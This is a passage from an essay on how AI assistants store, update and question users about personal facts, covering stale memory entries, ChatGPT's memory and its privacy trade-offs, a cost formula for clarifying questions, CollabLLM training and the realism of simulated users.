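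Sorting the best two matches by date put the current note first 92.5% of the time. But the outdated note usually stayed in the results, which can lead the assistant to a wrong answer even when the current note comes first. Murshed compared two versions of the memory that always returned the same note first and differed only in whether old notes followed it. When the notes had no dates, the language models answering from them were 29.5 and 65.6 points less accurate with the old notes included.

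Overwriting old notes avoids this, but the system has to detect when two notes concern the same fact. A system that matched exact names ranked the current note first 97.2% of the time when every note used the full name, but 16.9% when later notes used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard. A more flexible name matcher reached 71.4% with the short forms, or 83.1% when Murshed also applied it to the question.

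Facts about Maya are probably harder to match than facts about cyclists and politicians, because they have no names. She might refer to her notice period as "my notice", "the three months" or "how long I'm stuck here". A record with fixed entries helps, but a model still has to decide which entry a remark belongs to.

Murshed found that Graphiti, a commercial memory system, marks a fact as out of date when a newer one arrives, but that its default search ignores the mark.

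A system can also rewrite stored facts too often. *AtomMem* (2026) compared two rules for updating them. One rewrote a fact whenever new information changed or extended it, and made 959 rewrites. The other, which rewrote a fact only when new information logically conflicted with it, made 301 rewrites and did better on every measure.

But a rule that updates an entry only when a new remark contradicts it could easily miss a change that the remark only implies. To see that "my father is ill and I'm moving north" conflicts with "I'd like a job near home", the system has to work out what the move means for the user's job search. Chao and colleagues built a prototype, CUPMem, that looks for such implications when the new remark arrives, by searching for older entries that the change might affect. This seems the right time to look, since a later search for her job preferences might miss the message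 about her father.

### What ChatGPT remembers

ChatGPT's memory is much looser than Maya's table. According to OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, users can let ChatGPT draw on saved memories, such as a name or a dietary preference, and on information from past chats, though it doesn't remember every detail of those chats. OpenAI says the information from past chats can change as ChatGPT updates what is most useful to remember.

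In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash (2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries from 80 users. ChatGPT had created 96% of them without being asked. About half contained psychological insights about the user, and 28% contained personal data as European privacy law defines it. Dash found that 84% were directly grounded in what the user had said, which suggests that ChatGPT didn't invent most of them but doesn't show that they were true. For example, "User has a three-month notice period" would count as grounded because Maya said it.

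OpenAI has since reported large improvements. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives these figures for 2025 and 2026:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Long-term accuracy | 52.2% | 75.1% |

Better recall doesn't by itself prevent stale values, however, as the models' errors in HorizonBench showed.

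### The privacy objection

Maya's record would help her assistant, but it would also be useful to anyone who wanted to learn about her private life. The main objection, as kirangarimella puts it in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, is that a memory file is a short summary of what the system selected, whereas chat histories are long and full of recipes and half-finished questions. Someone who wanted that information quickly would choose the memory file. The file can also affect later answers, for example when an entry about depression shapes replies to unrelated health questions.

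A critic could fairly say that the detailed record I'd want for Maya's sake is worse for privacy than a vague one. It lists what she is wrong about and what she wants to hide from her manager. It also includes information about her father's health, which he never agreed to have recorded.

The best reply is that an assistant will form some view of Maya whether or not it keeps a record, and she can at least inspect a record, unlike a pattern of activity inside the network. The Decoder reports that ChatGPT now has a summary page, sorted into categories such as work and travel, where users can choose "Make a correction" or "Don't mention this again". If Maya saw "three-month notice period" there, she might check her contract. Dash proposes stepping in earlier, with a tool that warns users what a message might reveal about them and suggests another wording.

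This answers the part of the objection about errors and surprises. It doesn't help her father, who has no account to check, and it doesn't protect her from someone who obtains the file. It also works only if the page is complete, and OpenAI acknowledges that the summary may not include everything ChatGPT remembers, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*. "Don't mention this again" may not mean forgetting either, since a fact can influence a reply that never mentions it.

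Users can turn memory off or use temporary chats, but then they have to explain themselves again each time. Assistants could instead keep sensitive entries only as long as a task needs them. For example, Maya's assistant could delete the entry on her worry about Tom once she has left, because it has no further use.

### When a question is worth asking

An assistant that asks doesn't have to store or infer as much, but every question takes some of the user's time. Asking is worthwhile when

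r × p × L > c

where p is the probability that the assistant's best guess is wrong, L is what a wrong guess would cost the user, r is the probability that her answer would put it right, and c is the cost of the question. Here are some questions for Maya, with invented numbers and costs in minutes of her time:

| Question | p | L | r | Expected saving | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you want part-time work? | 0.3 | 20 | 0.9 | 5.4 | 1 |
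| Should the letter be warm or formal? | 0.3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 1 |
| Is your notice period really three months? | 0.2 | 5,000 | 0.3 | 300 | 1 |
| Could you paste the notice clause? | 0.2 | 5,000 | 0.9 | 900 | 3 |

The assistant is as unsure about the tone of the letter as about the hours Maya wants, but only the hours are worth asking about, because she can fix the tone in a minute. The last two questions apply when the assistant no longer has the contract. Asking whether the period is really three months is worthwhile, but Maya may just say yes because she believes it is. Asking her for the clause is better, although it takes her longer to find.

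The formula treats each question separately, but people probably mind the fifth question more than the first. An assistant can make questions less of a burden by offering a draft at the same time, though the study by Laban and colleagues suggests that it may then stick too closely to that draft.

### Training a model to ask

Companies have mostly trained assistants on ratings of single replies, and a question tends to look worse than an answer when the rater can't see what follows. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) instead had a simulated user continue the conversation for a few turns after each possible reply, and rewarded the model based on the result. The reward was task success, minus a penalty for length, plus a rating of how engaging the conversation was. A question could then earn a high reward if the user's answer led to better work later.

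CollabLLM is a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained this way. In a study, 201 people wrote documents with it or with an untrained version. Training raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. Instructing the untrained model to ask questions worked less well. People took longer with it than with CollabLLM, and one complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over." CollabLLM also made at least one person repeat information, which a written record might have prevented.

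The results are less encouraging on whether CollabLLM knows when to ask. Wu and colleagues tried it on a set of questions about texts, some ambiguous and some clear:

| | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Asked when it was clear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B before training | 16.3% | 9.6% |
| CollabLLM | 52.8% | 27.7% |

CollabLLM asked for clarification far more often than the untrained model, whether the question was ambiguous or clear. It was 1.9 times as likely to ask about an ambiguous question as about a clear one, hardly better than the untrained model's 1.7 and well below GPT-4o's 3.5. If one question in five were ambiguous, CollabLLM would ask about 11 useful questions and 22 unnecessary ones for every 100 it received. So the training mainly made the model more likely to ask. That is still an improvement if missing an ambiguity does much more harm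 than asking an extra question, as it would with Maya's notice period. The tested version was trained only on coding, and it might have judged better on coding questions.

A newer study, *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026), casts some doubt on the training method. The researchers trained copies of a small Qwen model against different simulated users, then had 283 people compare them in writing tasks modelled on CollabLLM's. People preferred the trained assistant 50.6% of the time, no better than chance, when the simulated user was an ordinary language model playing a role, as in CollabLLM. That rose to 58.1% when the simulated user was a model trained on real users' messages.

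Success with a simulated user can be misleading. The assistant that people were indifferent to had raised its score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 with the simulated user it trained on. These findings don't refute the CollabLLM study, which used a different model and different rewards and found benefits for real people.

### How realistic are simulated users?

Mind2Dialogue, CollabLLM and many of the tests of user modelling depend on simulated users, so it matters how they differ from real ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers of an airline or a shop, then gave 31 simulators the same 165 tasks. They scored how closely each simulator matched the people in its behaviour, its ratings of the service and how often the assistant succeeded. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people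 compared with each other scored 92.7.

The simulated customers were too polite and too much alike. They gave all their details at the start, rarely seemed unsure, and changed course when the assistant made a mistake instead of objecting. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" that makes assistants look more successful than they are.

AI models make poor simulated users partly because companies train them to be good assistants. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) found in *Flipping the Dialogue* that better assistants made worse simulated users. They instead trained a model, UserLM, on the user's side of about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. A GPT-4o assistant solved 74.6% of coding and maths problems when GPT-4o played the user, but only 57.4% when UserLM did. Some of that drop may come from UserLM, a small model, explaining problems badly in ways that people wouldn't, but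 real users do paraphrase and leave things out.

A simulator trained on real messages can still be unrealistic on some tasks. UserLM scored only 62.0 on the customer service tasks, below most of the ordinary models in the main comparison. It reacted to errors much as people do but was poor at giving out information at a natural rate. It had learned from open-ended chats, where users don't have to supply details such as a booking reference. Suh and colleagues tested their assistants on writing, which is much closer to those chats. This may be why learning from real messages helped there.

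In *HumanLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator to match the beliefs, goals, emotions, values, stance and communication style expressed in a real person's reply. It beat the best alternatives by 16.3% on average, and 111 people judged its replies closest to their own more often than those of two other models. But its absolute scores were low. On conversations with AI assistants, it scored 6.1 out of 100 for matching what the user really said next. This is a harsh standard, because a simulator can be useful if it writes something a user might plausibly say, even if this user didn't. Still, the score suggests that nobody can yet simulate a particular person like Maya in conversation with an assistant.

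Simulators also often give a user a fixed personality, but people vary a good deal from one situation to another. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) estimated 26 characteristics, such as anxiety and willingness to take risks, from 5,001 Reddit posts by 1,667 people, who had each written three posts in different forums. About 74% of the variation was between posts by the same person, and 26% was between people. Li and colleagues cite this result as a reason for tracking changing preferences in HorizonBench.

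The true share for momentary states is probably lower. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) points out that the calculation didn't remove measurement noise, so every error in rating a post counts as a change in the person. The errors may be large, since the two methods Harry and colleagues used to rate the posts had an average correlation of only 0.06 on individual characteristics. Harry and colleagues argue that noise wouldn't give such similar figures for all 26 characteristics, but it could if the ratings for each were about equally noisy. Someone who posts about depression in one forum and savings in another will also seem to change more than someone who spends three weeks discussing one resignation.

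It is still reasonable to prefer user simulators with a changing state. In Mind2Dialogue, simulated users with a written state became slightly more faithful to their personas over 20 turns, while those without one became slightly less faithful.

The most worrying difference for a user like Maya is that simulated users reveal too much. A language model told "you wrongly believe that your notice period is three months" may mention this belief early, and an assistant trained on such users will learn to rely on the hint. Maya doesn't know she is wrong, so she has no reason to bring it up. An assistant that is good at finding false beliefs in simulated users may therefore do worse with her, and the only way to find out is to test it with people who really are mistaken about something.
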